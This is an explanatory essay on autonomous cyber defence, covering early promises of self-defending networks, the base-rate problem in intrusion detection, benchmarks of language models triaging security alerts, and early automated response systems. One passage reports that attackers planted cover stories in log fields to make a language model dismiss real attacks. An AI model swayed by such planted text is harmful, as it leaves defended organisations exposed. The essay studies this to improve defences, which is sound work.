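# Trusted autonomy in cyber defence: what was expected, what was delivered and what research should target

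## What trusted autonomy means and what was expected of it

Trusted autonomy in cyber defence is the attempt to build software that protects computer networks without waiting for instructions and that people have good reason to rely on. In 2018 Andrew Dowse, writing from the Australian Department of Defence, concluded that the development of trusted autonomy had not met expectations, and called for more investment in research. Those expectations, by then about seventeen years old, came from academic computer scientists, IBM and the US armed forces, who expected networks to detect an intruder, remove the intruder and repair the damage with no person involved.

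Much of the work of defending a network is routine. A sizeable organisation has a security operations centre, the team and tools that monitor its networks and handle incidents. Sensors record events such as logins, downloads and programs starting. Software sifts these events and raises alerts. Analysts decide which alerts indicate attacks, then act or ask someone else to.

Cyber defence runs in a loop of five steps: observe, judge, choose, act and recover. Suppose that at three in the morning an accounts clerk's computer begins copying files from a server it has never used before. The defender needs a record of the copying (observe) and must decide whether it is a thief with a stolen password or a badly scheduled backup (judge). The defender then either picks a response action, meaning a change that stops or limits an attack, or leaves everything alone and keeps watching (choose). Response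 actions here include cutting the computer off, blocking the traffic and disabling the clerk's account. Carrying one out takes access rights on the machines concerned and permission to use them (act). Afterwards a person or a program has to remove what the intruder left behind, close the hole and put the computer back into service (recover). An error in one step affects the steps after it. Mistaking a harmless backup for a theft does little damage if it only raises an alert, but a good deal more if software acts on it. The loop is also only as fast as its slowest step, so waiting for one manager's approval can delay the whole response.

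IBM announced its programme of "autonomic", or self-managing, computing in 2001, and a column on software agents was titled "Trusted Autonomy" in 2002. By 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted systems that could heal themselves after an attack. The US Air Force gave autonomy a leading place in its plans of 2010, 2012 and 2015. In 2016 DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between machines that found and patched software flaws without human help. Dowse's verdict followed in 2018. In the 2020s research groups began to train defenders on simulated networks by reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward), and then to build them from large language models connected to tools.

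### Automation, autonomy and trust

An automated system carries out steps that people fixed in advance, whereas an autonomous system chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, in situations nobody specified in advance. A mail gateway that rejects every message from a listed address is automated, however many messages it handles. Autonomous cyber defence is software that detects attacks on a network and also chooses and carries out the response. This definition excludes detectors that only raise alarms, however sophisticated they are.

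American defence officials slowly came to make much the same distinction. Grabowski and Rajkowski (2013) reviewed more than 100 planning documents in *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy*, a study for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. They found that the Department of Defense began to treat autonomy as a distinct capability only in 2011. A roadmap from that year described automatic systems as fully preprogrammed and autonomous systems as directing themselves toward a goal. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the debate over definitions a waste of time and money. It proposed counting any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous. That definition is too loose for networks, since it would include a spam filter, but it focuses on delegation, which an outsider can check. Only 14 of the documents in the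 survey dealt with autonomy at any length, and most of those were about unmanned vehicles or robots, not software that protects other software.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely whether it will behave acceptably. An analyst may switch off a trustworthy system after one night of poor performance, or accept a poor system's recommendations because they sound confident. Calibrated reliance means relying on a system as much as its reliability warrants, and assurance is the evidence, from before and during use, that it will behave acceptably. Trusted autonomy is autonomy that people have good grounds to rely on, and the term also names the research field that looks for those grounds. Writers often confuse trust with trustworthiness. Dowse, for example, describes trust as a characteristic of the agent, which acts predictably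 and reliably and draws on reputable sources. This describes trustworthiness and leaves open whether anyone in the operations centre will trust the agent.

### What the early texts promised

Huhns and Buell's column *Trusted Autonomy* (2002) is about software agents on the web, but its argument also applies to network defence. Its examples of growing autonomy include planners that schedule combat missions, spacecraft out of human contact for years, and supply chains that might one day run themselves. Huhns and Buell argue that as such missions become longer and more complicated, the software controlling them becomes large and complex. Nobody can foresee every situation it will meet, so nobody can test it fully. People will have to trust it anyway, and they need "a principled basis for that trust".

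Huhns and Buell considered several bases for trust. They argued that people trust what they understand, so designers should describe complex systems at a level that hides the complexity and presents the agent as a member of a team. They also hoped to give agents explicit ethics that people could inspect and endorse. For example, a robotic tank that valued human life would not run over its own troops to finish a job. Their distinction between security and trust is the most useful idea for cyber defence. Security establishes who a party is and what it may do, while trust concerns whether that party will choose the right actions from those permitted. If a defender has the right to disable user accounts, security alone would not stop it from disabling all of them.

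None of this was a method of testing, and Huhns and Buell did not claim it was. They listed as an open question whether an explicit philosophy would help agents handle unanticipated emergencies. They also noted, when discussing sources of information, that it often takes several favourable signs to establish trust and only one bad sign to revoke it.

IBM promised more in its manifesto of October 2001, *Autonomic Computing*. The manifesto warned that, at the rates of growth at the time, there would not be enough skilled staff to keep the world's computers running, and cited estimates that more than 200 million workers would be needed. IBM proposed copying the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and temperature without conscious attention. One of the eight properties such a system would need was self-protection, the ability to detect, identify and defend itself against attacks.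 Against viruses, IBM could already point to a "digital immune system", which spotted suspicious code, sent it to a central analysis centre and distributed a cure without the user being aware of it. When the intruder was human, however, detection software alerted an administrator, and experts then had to examine and analyse the problem and repair the system. IBM expected more incidents than the available experts could handle, and concluded that machines would have to take over more of the process.

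Two of the company's researchers, Kephart and Chess (2003), turned the vision into an architecture in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. Each component would have a manager, a piece of software that monitors the component and its surroundings, analyses what it finds, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge throughout. This is the defender's loop, except that recovery is treated separately, as "self-healing". At the time, people detected attacks and recovered from them manually. An autonomic system would defend itself automatically and use early warnings to prevent wider failures. Kephart and Chess gave no date beyond "many years", but they expected software first to collect information for administrators, then to advise them, and then, as the technology and people's faith in it improved, to make and carry out lower-level decisions.

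Kephart and Chess thought it virtually impossible to build test systems as large and complex as real ones, and suggested trying out new components in place, alongside established ones that did a similar job. They also warned about policies, the goals and limits that people set for a self-managing system and that it acts on. An attacker who altered those policies would gain far more leverage than over an ordinary system, and mistakes in stating a goal would have larger consequences too.

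The most specific promise about security came from the same company in the same year. In *Security in an autonomic computing environment*, Chess, Palmer and White (2003) wrote that autonomic systems would detect intrusions on their own, eliminate them and restore themselves to an uncompromised state. A few paragraphs later they conceded that detection can never be certain, because even the best methods produce false alarms, miss attacks or do both. They added that once people step back from direct control, their common sense is no longer there to catch the mistakes. They also distinguished the attitude of trust from the property of being trustworthy better than most. They wrote that the people who decide to adopt such a system must have good reason to trust that it will serve their purposes.

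Military sponsors took up the idea quickly. DARPA's Self-Regenerative Systems programme sought systems that could respond automatically to cyberattacks and diagnose and heal themselves, according to Nextgov's *Computer, heal thyself* (2004). The main theme of the U.S. Air Force chief scientist's *Report on Technology Horizons* (2010) was greater use of autonomy in nearly every kind of operation. The Air Force expected autonomy to lower manpower costs and let it operate faster than adversaries limited to human decision speeds. The obstacle was the one Huhns and Buell had described. A highly adaptive system can face so many possible inputs that testers can cover only an insignificant fraction of them, and without new verification methods nobody could certify more than fairly low levels of autonomy. The Air Force estimated that developing those methods might take a decade or more. Adversaries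 who did not insist on certification could field their systems sooner.

In the U.S. Air Force's *Cyber Vision 2025* (2012), planners went further and attached years to what they wanted from research. The entries that bear most directly on a self-defending network are these:

| Aim | Fiscal years 2012–15 | Fiscal years 2016–20 | Fiscal years 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep missions running | Partly automatic mapping of missions onto networks, and partly automatic handling of anomalies | Real-time awareness and control of the Air Force network | Autonomous assurance and management of missions in cyberspace |
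| Make networks agile and resilient | Architectures that change form and reconstitute themselves | Identifying vulnerabilities, and adapting to them, while systems run | Networks that reconfigure and heal themselves |

These were desired outcomes of research, not a delivery schedule, but they are the closest the early literature comes to a promise with a deadline. The last column, which holds the most ambitious entries, covers U.S. fiscal years 2021 to 2025. Dowse published before that period began in October 2020, so the 2018 verdict could not cover those entries. The period ended in September 2025. The hopes changed little in the meantime. In *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), the U.S. Air Force's chief scientist still expected autonomy to reduce the need for staff and shorten critical operations, in cyberspace as elsewhere.

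### Dowse's five needs

Dowse wrote as a customer for trusted autonomy. The department's main network had over 100,000 users, and its internet gateway received about two million legitimate emails a week. Within twelve months, blocked emails had risen from roughly the number of legitimate ones to four times as many. Dowse argued that adding staff in proportion would not keep up with such growth. The chapter sets out what the department needed from trusted autonomy under five headings.

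*Volume* is the load on the analysts. Filters already reduced events to a smaller number of candidate incidents, but people still had to examine the candidates and made many of the decisions to release traffic. Dowse wanted the ratio of total events to events needing manual analysis to keep rising. That requires trust in both the filter and its sources of information.

*Visualisation* is the picture of the network on which people base decisions. A commander wants to know whether a system is available for a mission, while a network operator wants to know what is wrong with it, so they need different views of consistent facts. The software that draws the picture runs in the environment it depicts, so an intruder or a fault that reaches it can corrupt the defenders' view of everything else.

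*Velocity* is time to action. The department's procedures took hours, if not days, to resolve network problems, and a serious attack can call for decisions much sooner. Dowse drew on John Boyd, the American military theorist who held that the side with the shorter cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting gains the advantage. At a minimum, software should recommend responses based on knowledge of the network, the threat and the business the network supports. The ultimate goal might be to remove the human in the loop, the person who must approve an action before it happens. Dowse judged that the trust this requires did not seem within reach at the time.

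*Variety* refers to the range of threats. The department's tools focused on recognising known attacks by matching signatures (patterns left by earlier attacks). Dowse asked for systems that learn what normal activity looks like and detect departures from it, because sophisticated intruders and disloyal employees may not match any signature.

*Variability* refers to differences within the defender's own organisation. Business units ran their own networks with uneven discipline, old applications remained in use, and staff behaviour ranged from cautious to reckless. Services also differed in importance, so the same response might matter little on one machine and do serious damage on another. Dowse imagined an agent that would monitor the environment for departures from the rules and possibly act to reduce the risk. But the department could not accept local, independent decisions about risk,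 because a breach in one place may spread through the whole network. An autonomous defender would therefore have to weigh its immediate mission against the safety of the systems connected to it.

These needs require very different degrees of autonomy. Better filters and anomaly detectors would go far toward meeting the needs for volume and variety while leaving every response to people. Much of the compliance work under variability consists of checking machines against a written standard, which is automation rather than autonomy. Only velocity, at its extreme, requires software that chooses and acts on its own. A department could therefore buy useful software that meets most of the needs on Dowse's list and still lack the autonomy that IBM had promised.

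### Whether the term contradicts itself

Dowse raises a problem that money alone may not solve. If a trusted system is one that behaves predictably, evaluators must be able to establish that it does. An autonomous system does not act in an obviously deterministic way, so its predictability is hard to measure. Dowse writes that trusted autonomy might therefore be an "oxymoron", or at least a challenge for developers and researchers.

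Academics working on self-managing systems had met the same problem more than a decade earlier. In *Academic Panel* (2005), a discussion by de Lemos, McCann and colleagues, Rogério de Lemos described a trade-off between a system's capacity to manage itself and the trust that other systems can place in it. Engineers can remove the uncertainty from some designs, but others need it to adapt. One example was a group of devices that learn to detect new anomalies and could share their new detectors with one another. Sharing was not yet automatic, because a human expert had to validate each detector first.

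Trusted autonomy is less contradictory than the word "oxymoron" suggests, because a system can be predictable in some respects and not in others. Few people can foresee a strong chess program's next move, but anyone can foresee that it will be legal and probably good. Operations centre staff likewise need to know that the defender will never isolate certain servers, that it seldom isolates the wrong machine, and that they can reverse what it does, but they don't need to know in advance which computer it will isolate. Engineers can impose limits and testers can estimate error rates. However, as de Lemos and colleagues identified, narrowing the set of permitted actions reduces the system's autonomy along with the trust it needs.

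This answers only part of the objection, because an error rate from past tests holds for the future only while conditions stay similar, and in cyber defence an opponent is working to change them. Chess and colleagues made this point by comparing intrusions with ordinary breakdowns. Engineers generally assume that faults in different parts of a system occur independently, but an attacker deliberately compromises several parts together and tries to hide the traces. A network defender's good record against last year's attacks is therefore weaker evidence of future reliability than an autopilot's good record in ordinary weather.

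### Three measures of success

Dowse describes the needs in detail but reports the shortfall in a single sentence of the conclusion and gives no measure of it. Dowse names no failed project or missed target and does not specify whose expectations were at stake. The sentence has some value as the judgement of someone inside a large defence organisation, but nobody can check it as it stands. Three measures can make it checkable.

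Performance in tests is the easiest to obtain. It covers the share of attacks a defender stops, the time it takes, and the amount of legitimate work it interrupts. The interruption matters as much as the other two, because a system could stop every intruder by disconnecting every computer. Tests make it possible to compare systems, but they tend to overstate how well those systems would perform on real networks, for the reason Kephart and Chess gave about the networks' size and complexity.

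Use on real networks is measured by whether an organisation runs the system outside a trial, on how many machines and for how long. It reflects difficulties that a test leaves out, such as old equipment, incomplete records and impatient users. However, it is weak evidence of autonomy, because an organisation may buy a product marketed as autonomous and use it only to sort alerts.

Delegated authority is permission for a system to take a given response action without a person approving it. It is the hardest of the three to fake, because an organisation that grants it has something to lose. The action has to be specified, because authority can be real but cover only narrow tasks that people have laid out beforehand. This was true of IBM's immune system, which was already distributing cures for viruses in 2001 without asking the user, and of Dowse's gateway, which blocked millions of emails.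 Kephart and Chess's proposed order, from collecting information to advising to acting, serves as a rough scale, but its upper end also needs to distinguish actions that are easy to reverse from actions that can halt a business.

A system can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. A defender may do well in every simulation without being deployed anywhere, while a product that runs on thousands of networks may only be allowed to give advice. IBM's self-protecting system would have had to score well on all of the measures, because it was meant to remove real intruders from ordinary companies' networks without human approval.

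## Detecting attacks: why alarms were too unreliable to act on

Every automatic response starts from a judgement that something is an attack, and researchers have put far more work into that judgement than into the response. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a report from the Alan Turing Institute and Georgetown University, found that most efforts to use artificial intelligence in the field aimed to detect intrusions so that people could choose what to do. Its example is HermeticWiper, a program that Russia used to disable Ukrainian computers just before the invasion of February 2022. Engineers analysed it and supplied signatures within hours, yet it was still disabling computers in Ukraine at least a month later. People continued to decide how to respond to alarms partly because attacks are so rare among the events on a network that even an accurate detector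 raises mostly false alarms.

### Signatures and anomalies

In signature matching, an analyst studies the traces a known attack leaves, such as a sequence of bytes in a file or a connection to a particular address, and writes a pattern that fits them. The detector compares each new event with its list of patterns and raises an alarm when one fits. Matching is fast. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) ran eleven families of detection system on a simulated network modelled on Google's published infrastructure, and measured about a microsecond per event for a list of 29 patterns. A match also indicates which attack to suspect. But the method misses any attack for which nobody has written a pattern, so the list needs constant additions. Microsoft has released CTI-REALM, a benchmark for AI agents that would do this work. Whoever writes a pattern must also decide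 how general to make it. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) observed that a more general pattern catches more variants of an attack but also raises more false alarms.

During a training period, anomaly detection software records which servers each account and machine contacts, at what hours, and how much data it moves. From these records it builds a baseline of normal activity, which may be a list of the pairs of account and server seen so far, or an average with a usual spread around it. It then scores each new event by its distance from the baseline and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The accounts clerk's computer that copies files at three in the morning from an unfamiliar server would stand out for both the hour and the server. Dowse asked for this method because it needs no signatures. However, the score measures only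 how unusual an event is, and a badly scheduled backup is unusual too. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Axelsson also noted that an attacker can gradually train such a system to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

Many systems combine weak signals of both kinds before they raise an alarm. In Canale's version, each person or device has a risk score r between 0 and 1, and a new signal of weight w changes it to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). One signal of weight 0.5 raises the score of a device with no history to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.75, past the alarm threshold of 0.7. An odd login and an odd download can therefore raise an alarm together even if neither would alone. The score halves every six hours, and frequently triggered rules carry less weight.

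### The base-rate calculation

A defender needs to know the probability that an attack is under way when the alarm goes off. Tests of a detector measure two other quantities. The detection rate, P(A | I), is the share of intrusions (I) that set off the alarm (A), and the false alarm rate, P(A | not I), is the share of harmless events that do. The base rate, P(I), is the share of all events that are intrusions.

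Bayes' rule connects them. Attacks that set off the alarm make up P(I) × P(A | I) of all events, and harmless events that set it off make up P(not I) × P(A | not I). Every alarm belongs to one of these groups, so the probability that an alarm is real is the attacks' share of the total:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) ÷ ( P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I) )

Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, and that one event in 10,000 is an attack. In a million events, it would catch 99 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless events. Of its 10,098 alarms, 99 would be real, or just under 1%. Axelsson introduced the problem with the same figures, applied to a medical test, and remarked that the answer often surprises people. Ignoring the base rate, which here is the share of events that are attacks, is called the base-rate fallacy.

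In Axelsson's harsher network example, a small site with a few dozen users might produce a million log records a day and suffer two intrusions, each appearing in ten records, so the base rate is two attack records in 100,000. A detector that caught every attack would still need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Even at a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. If the detector caught only 70% of attacks but kept the lower false alarm rate, the share of real alarms would fall only from two-thirds to 58%, so false alarms matter far more here than missed attacks.

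Canale's simulation shows the same effect in a modern setting. The 29 signatures found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day on a network producing about 415,000 events a day, or roughly one for every 90. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, the signatures found only 1% of the attacks. Combining signals found 49% with a limit of ten a day, but on a network ten times larger, the share of attacks that the detectors could find within that limit fell by half.

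Dowse's figures look far more favourable, but they cover only events that the Australian Department of Defence's systems had already filtered from a vastly larger flow of traffic. The department detected about 50,000 such events in 2015, of which 580 turned out to be incidents. If all 580 were attacks, the base rate was 1.16%. The same detector, with 99% detection and 1% false alarms, would flag 574 of the incidents and 494 of the 49,420 other events, so about 54% of its alarms would be real. This calculation leaves out attacks that the filters missed. It also assumes that the detector still wrongly flags only 1% of harmless events, even though the ones left after filtering are those that resemble attacks.

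| Share of events that are attacks | Share of alarms that are real, at 99% detection and 1% false alarms | False alarm rate needed for 99% of alarms to be real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 580 in 50,000 | 54% | 1 in 8,500 |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 1 in 100 |

In principle, requiring several detectors to agree could make alarms more reliable. An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds of an attack by 99, the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. If a second detector of the same quality also had to agree, the share of real alarms in the one-in-10,000 case would rise from 1% to about 50%, and a third would raise it to 99%. But the detectors' errors would have to be independent, and two programs reading the same log are likely to mistake the same backup for an attack.

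How reliable an alarm has to be depends on the response to it. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, a CrowdStrike study, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) asked analysts at a large security operations centre how accurate software had to be to handle alerts. The analysts were comfortable with software closing alerts if it was right 98% of the time, and with software moving alerts to the front of the queue if 99% of those were malicious. An analyst there spends about an hour on each alert. At that rate, one analyst would need more than 1,200 working days to check the 10,098 alarms in the worked example, so a detector of that quality is too unreliable even for human review unless its alarms are filtered first.

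With a better filter, a person can work with alarms even if half are false, because each false one wastes only an hour. But if software isolates a machine after every alarm, each false alarm disrupts whoever was using that machine. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. An organisation therefore needs a rule for how much confidence justifies action, and the rule can be no more reliable than the confidence figure it uses.

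### Early tests and working operations centres

To measure a false alarm rate, testers need realistic harmless traffic, which proved harder to obtain than attacks. In the most ambitious early attempt, Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology evaluated intrusion detectors for DARPA in 1998 and 1999. According to Axelsson's 2000 review of the published results, the testers simulated a network with background traffic like that of a large Air Force base and a research institute, then inserted attacks that ranged from flooding the network to taking full control of a workstation. All the participating detectors used signatures. The best came close to the performance Axelsson's example required, while two others had false alarm rates at least ten times as high.

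Axelsson doubted that the good result would carry over to real networks. Detection rates fell sharply on attacks the detectors had not met before, but false alarms did not rise. Axelsson suspected that the testers had changed the attacks between training and testing but not the background traffic. A detector with far too narrow a model of harmless traffic would have passed such a test but failed on a real network. The evaluators had not argued that their traffic was representative, and US export restrictions kept Axelsson from examining it. John McHugh published a detailed critique, also in 2000, that raised some of the same questions and many others.

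Anomaly detectors did worse in the studies Axelsson reviewed, with false alarm rates often orders of magnitude above the requirement. The exception was a study by Warrender and colleagues (1999), which trained detectors on the sequences of requests that nine Unix programs made to the operating system, mostly on machines in real use. Some of these detectors came close to the requirement. Programs behave more repetitively than people, which may be why their normal behaviour is easier to learn.

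Ten years later, in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined the wider question of why machine learning had achieved so little in network intrusion detection outside the laboratory. Khanna and colleagues cite the paper for two difficulties. One is extreme class imbalance, which is the base-rate problem as it appears in training, where the software is given a great many examples of harmless events and hardly any of attacks. The other is a wide semantic gap between what a detector measures and what its operator needs to know. A detector can report that an account contacted eleven new servers tonight. Whether this is an intruder or an engineer moving a database depends on facts that may not be in the traffic and that better statistics would not supply.

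Analysts in working operations centres describe the same problem. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) titled their study of analysts' views on security alarms *99% False Positives*. The study was qualitative, so the figure is not a measured rate, but it matches the share of false alarms in the worked example. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, explain that many false alarms are "benign triggers", where the rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. Only someone who knows the local context can tell, which is another example of the semantic gap. Tightening the pattern to exclude such cases also makes the rule miss attackers who behave like administrators.

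### Language models as investigators

Large language models offered a new way to close that gap, because they can read logs, search for related records and explain their verdicts. Early results on the underlying skills were modest. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and CrowdStrike, gave models multiple-choice questions and counted an answer as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one. Models correctly answered 23 to 34% of the questions about how malicious software behaves, where guessing would have scored under 1%, and 43 to 53% of those about reports on attackers. Reasoning at length before answering improved scores less than it does in mathematics or programming. Cisco's security research group, Talos, tried 66 combinations of model and reasoning effort on a log-analysis task and found that more effort often cost more without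 improving the result, and sometimes lowered the score.

Investigation is closer to an analyst's job. For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) staged eight multi-stage attacks on the cloud systems of a fictional company and collected the logs in 57 database tables. A model receives one alert and a question whose answer lies elsewhere in the logs, such as the identity of a compromised account. It has up to 25 steps to query the database and answer, and earns partial credit for intermediate findings. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606 out of 1, about twice the older GPT-4o's 0.293. The logs included alerts from conventional detectors, which helped a great deal. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o scored 0.459 with the alerts alone, 0.260 with both alerts and raw logs, and 0.213 without the alerts.

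The models did far worse when they weren't told where to start. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked for the exact times of malicious events, with no hints. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged an average of 3.8% of them. Stronger models have appeared since those results from April 2026, but the gap between these scores and the ExCyTIn-Bench scores suggests that a starting alert helps a great deal.

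Most proposals therefore place the language model after the detectors, to sort their alerts (triage). *Before You Hand Over the Wheel (2026)* reports that GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly, including all 50 harmless ones. That is a strong result, but half of the alerts were real attacks, as in the bottom row of the table above. Fifty harmless alerts are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A model that wrongly flags almost 6% of harmless alerts would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of classifying all 50 correctly.

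Tsegai and colleagues used a more natural mixture of 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attacks, and made each system search the logs for its own evidence. Five common designs, all running on GPT-4.1, dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts. The transcripts show that this happened because the models tended to treat an empty search result as evidence that there was no attack, although it meant only that one search had found nothing. Asking a model to review its own verdict made the results worse. In review, one design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

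The researchers then built a system of three agents. One proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts, and 95% of the alerts it escalated were real. However, the attacks were not very varied, as 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. On a second scenario with other kinds of attack, the system missed one of 20.

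These scores also imply that the system wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, a false alarm rate of 1.2%. Its error rates are therefore very close to those of the detector in the worked example, and it did well because 18% of the alerts it received were attacks. At the same error rates, about half of its escalations would be real with Dowse's proportion of incidents, and fewer than 1% with one attack in 10,000. An event that has already tripped a rule is harder to judge than an ordinary one, so this doesn't make the system a poor one. But the proportion of its escalations that are real depends on the filters in front of it.

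Unlike the other tests, the one by Khanna and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of real alerts that analysts had labelled in the course of their work. General-purpose models without special training were right on only 55 to 67% of a sample. A smaller model trained on the labels reached 82.6% on the full test set. At its strictest setting, 98.9% of the alerts it marked as malicious were malicious, and it found 53% of all the malicious alerts. This is the best evidence so far that software can confirm an attack reliably enough to act on. The mix of alerts again helped the results, because the scores on the sample imply that about 60% of its alerts were malicious.

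Attackers can also influence the model through log fields, which often contain text they control, such as file names. In Canale's simulation, a language model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw but also dismissed 31 to 44% of the attacks, and cover stories planted in these fields made it dismiss more. Canale got better results when fixed rules first decided which alerts the model could close. With Gemini 4 as the model, the complete system kept alerts for 61% of attacks, with about six false alarms a day. It detected 17% of attacks of the types held back during tuning.

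Language models have therefore narrowed the semantic gap and made alerts much faster and cheaper to investigate. The three-agent system of Tsegai and colleagues took 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with an hour for an analyst at CrowdStrike's partner centre. Defenders can now investigate alarms that analysts would have had to ignore, and each piece of independent evidence improves the odds of telling a real attack from a false alarm. But the base rate of attacks is as low as ever, and unfamiliar attacks still escape detection, as they did in DARPA's tests.

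### The missing data and confidence scores

Much of this evidence comes from staged attacks or invented companies, because organisations rarely publish their logs. Canale built a simulator because outsiders cannot study the logs of a very large provider. Canale also ran the same detectors on a real public log of 58 days of logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The detectors found the testers' staged intrusions only once without exceeding the false alarm budget. CrowdStrike's alerts are real, but they came from a single centre. Logs are sensitive because they reveal what employees do and where a network is weak. Lohn and colleagues acknowledged that releasing data about networks and threats was delicate, but urged governments and companies to coordinate it.

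A useful shared collection would have to be large, with attacks as rare as they are in practice. To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one harmless event in a million, testers need about three million harmless events with no false alarms. The labels should come from investigations. Chona and colleagues derived theirs from detection rules, which is practical, but a model then gets no credit for finding an attack that no rule describes. The collection would also need regular additions of new harmless activity and new attacks, so that testers could train detectors on one period and test them on a later one.

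Research would also have to supply confidence scores that match real frequencies, so that nine in ten alerts rated 90% likely to be attacks are attacks. Language models do not provide such scores unaided. Khanna and colleagues found that once a model has reasoned to a verdict, it assigns that verdict near-certain confidence whether it is right or wrong. A second model, not trained for the task, gave nearly the same confidence to all of the first model's answers, so no alert reached the 98% needed to close it automatically. Khanna and colleagues had to train the second model on examples of right and wrong verdicts.

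Even then, the scores soon became less reliable. The researchers used two weeks of alerts to set a score threshold at which 98% of the alerts the system closed would be harmless. In the following week, only 90.8% of closed alerts were harmless, so about nine in every hundred were malicious instead of two.

Scores also do not transfer between organisations without adjustment. If a system learned its scores on data in which half the events were attacks, a score of 99% means that the evidence favours an attack by 99 to one. On a network where one event in 10,000 is an attack, the same evidence gives a probability of just under 1%. Each organisation therefore has to estimate its own base rate of attacks and keep checking the scores against outcomes. To do that, analysts have to investigate a random sample of the alerts the software has closed, because otherwise nobody would find out which of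 them were attacks.

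## Choosing a response: rules, planners and learning agents

Even with a well-calibrated alarm, a defender still has to decide how to respond. Suppose a detector puts the chance that an intruder is using the accounts clerk's computer at 54%. Disconnecting the computer might stop a theft, but it might also ruin the monthly payroll run. Leaving it connected might do no harm or give a thief another hour. To choose well, the defender needs to know which actions are available, what each would probably do to the attacker and to the organisation, and how much each outcome matters. At first, designers had people write this knowledge down as rules or as a model of the network. Since about 2021, researchers have mostly tried to build software that learns it from simulated attacks.

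### DARPA's survivable systems

By 1999 DARPA was funding systems designed to keep working even when an attack succeeded. In a proposal to the agency, Shrobe, Doyle and Szolovits (2000) argued that trust and rational decision making should replace protection as the core of such systems. One of the programmes was OASIS (Organically Assured & Survivable Information Systems). A briefing of the same name by its manager, Lala (2003), began with Code Red, a worm that infected 250,000 computers in nine hours in July 2001. It spread too fast for people to respond machine by machine.

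BBN Technologies, an American research company, built several of the systems, which its researcher Partha Pal reviewed in a talk, *Adapt, Automate or Perish* (2018). The earliest, APOD (1999–2003), connected sensors directly to responses. When a service slowed down or an intrusion detector raised an alarm, a preprogrammed loop reserved more bandwidth, moved a copy of the service to another machine, blocked the source of the traffic or changed the ports in use. A red team, a group hired to play the attacker, then tried to shut down an application that APOD was defending. The team had succeeded at once without APOD in place, but most single attacks failed against it and the team had to combine several. Its successful attempts took about 45 minutes on average and never less than about ten. APOD slowed the application's responses by 5 to 20%.

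That is a good result for simple rules, because 45 minutes is long enough for a person to step in. But the test covered only attempts to make a service unavailable. An attacker who knows a fixed response can also plan around it or trigger it on purpose, so BBN's next system, ITUA, made its responses unpredictable.

In 2002 DARPA set a harder test. Researchers had to make an existing information system survive unconstrained attack by a red team with the abilities of a nation state, according to *Effective Monitoring of a Survivable Distributed Networked Information System* (Rubel, Atighetchi and colleagues, 2008). Sanders said in a keynote talk that DPASA, the project that attempted this, lasted two and a half years, employed about 25 people and cost $11 million. Its designers split a military system for sharing information into four redundant parts and placed layers of barriers in front of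 the important functions. Pal calls DPASA a high-water mark in survivable design and says it showed the need for automation.

CSISM (2005–2007) was the attempt to supply it. *Using a Cognitive Architecture to Automate Cyberdefense Reasoning* (Benjamin, Pal and colleagues, 2008) gives the goal as expert-level responses in real time, from uncertain and incomplete information. The program treated each alert as an accusation by one part of the system against another, and each observation as evidence. It looked for proofs and for consistent claims to decide which parts the attacker controlled, then chose the available response that best remedied the situation. In controlled red-team experiments, its decisions came close to those of a defender who knew the truth. However, it could reason only from a description of the network that experts had to write by hand. Pal recalls that a model in which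 the program could prove its hypotheses fast enough was "very very hard" to build.

DARPA had meanwhile set a more ambitious goal of building military systems that would learn and automatically improve at delivering critical services. DARPA (2004) chose eleven projects for this work, under its Self-Regenerative Systems programme, with expected contracts of $815,000 to $1.35 million each. Such systems would have to learn much of what CSISM's experts had written down.

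### Playbooks

Ordinary organisations adopted playbooks, which are much closer to APOD. A playbook is a list of steps attached to a type of alert. If a signature for password theft fires on a workstation, the playbook might isolate the workstation, disable the account and open a ticket for an analyst. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) note in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that playbooks already isolate or reinstall machines in production without a person in the loop. They know of no production defender that learned its responses by reinforcement learning.

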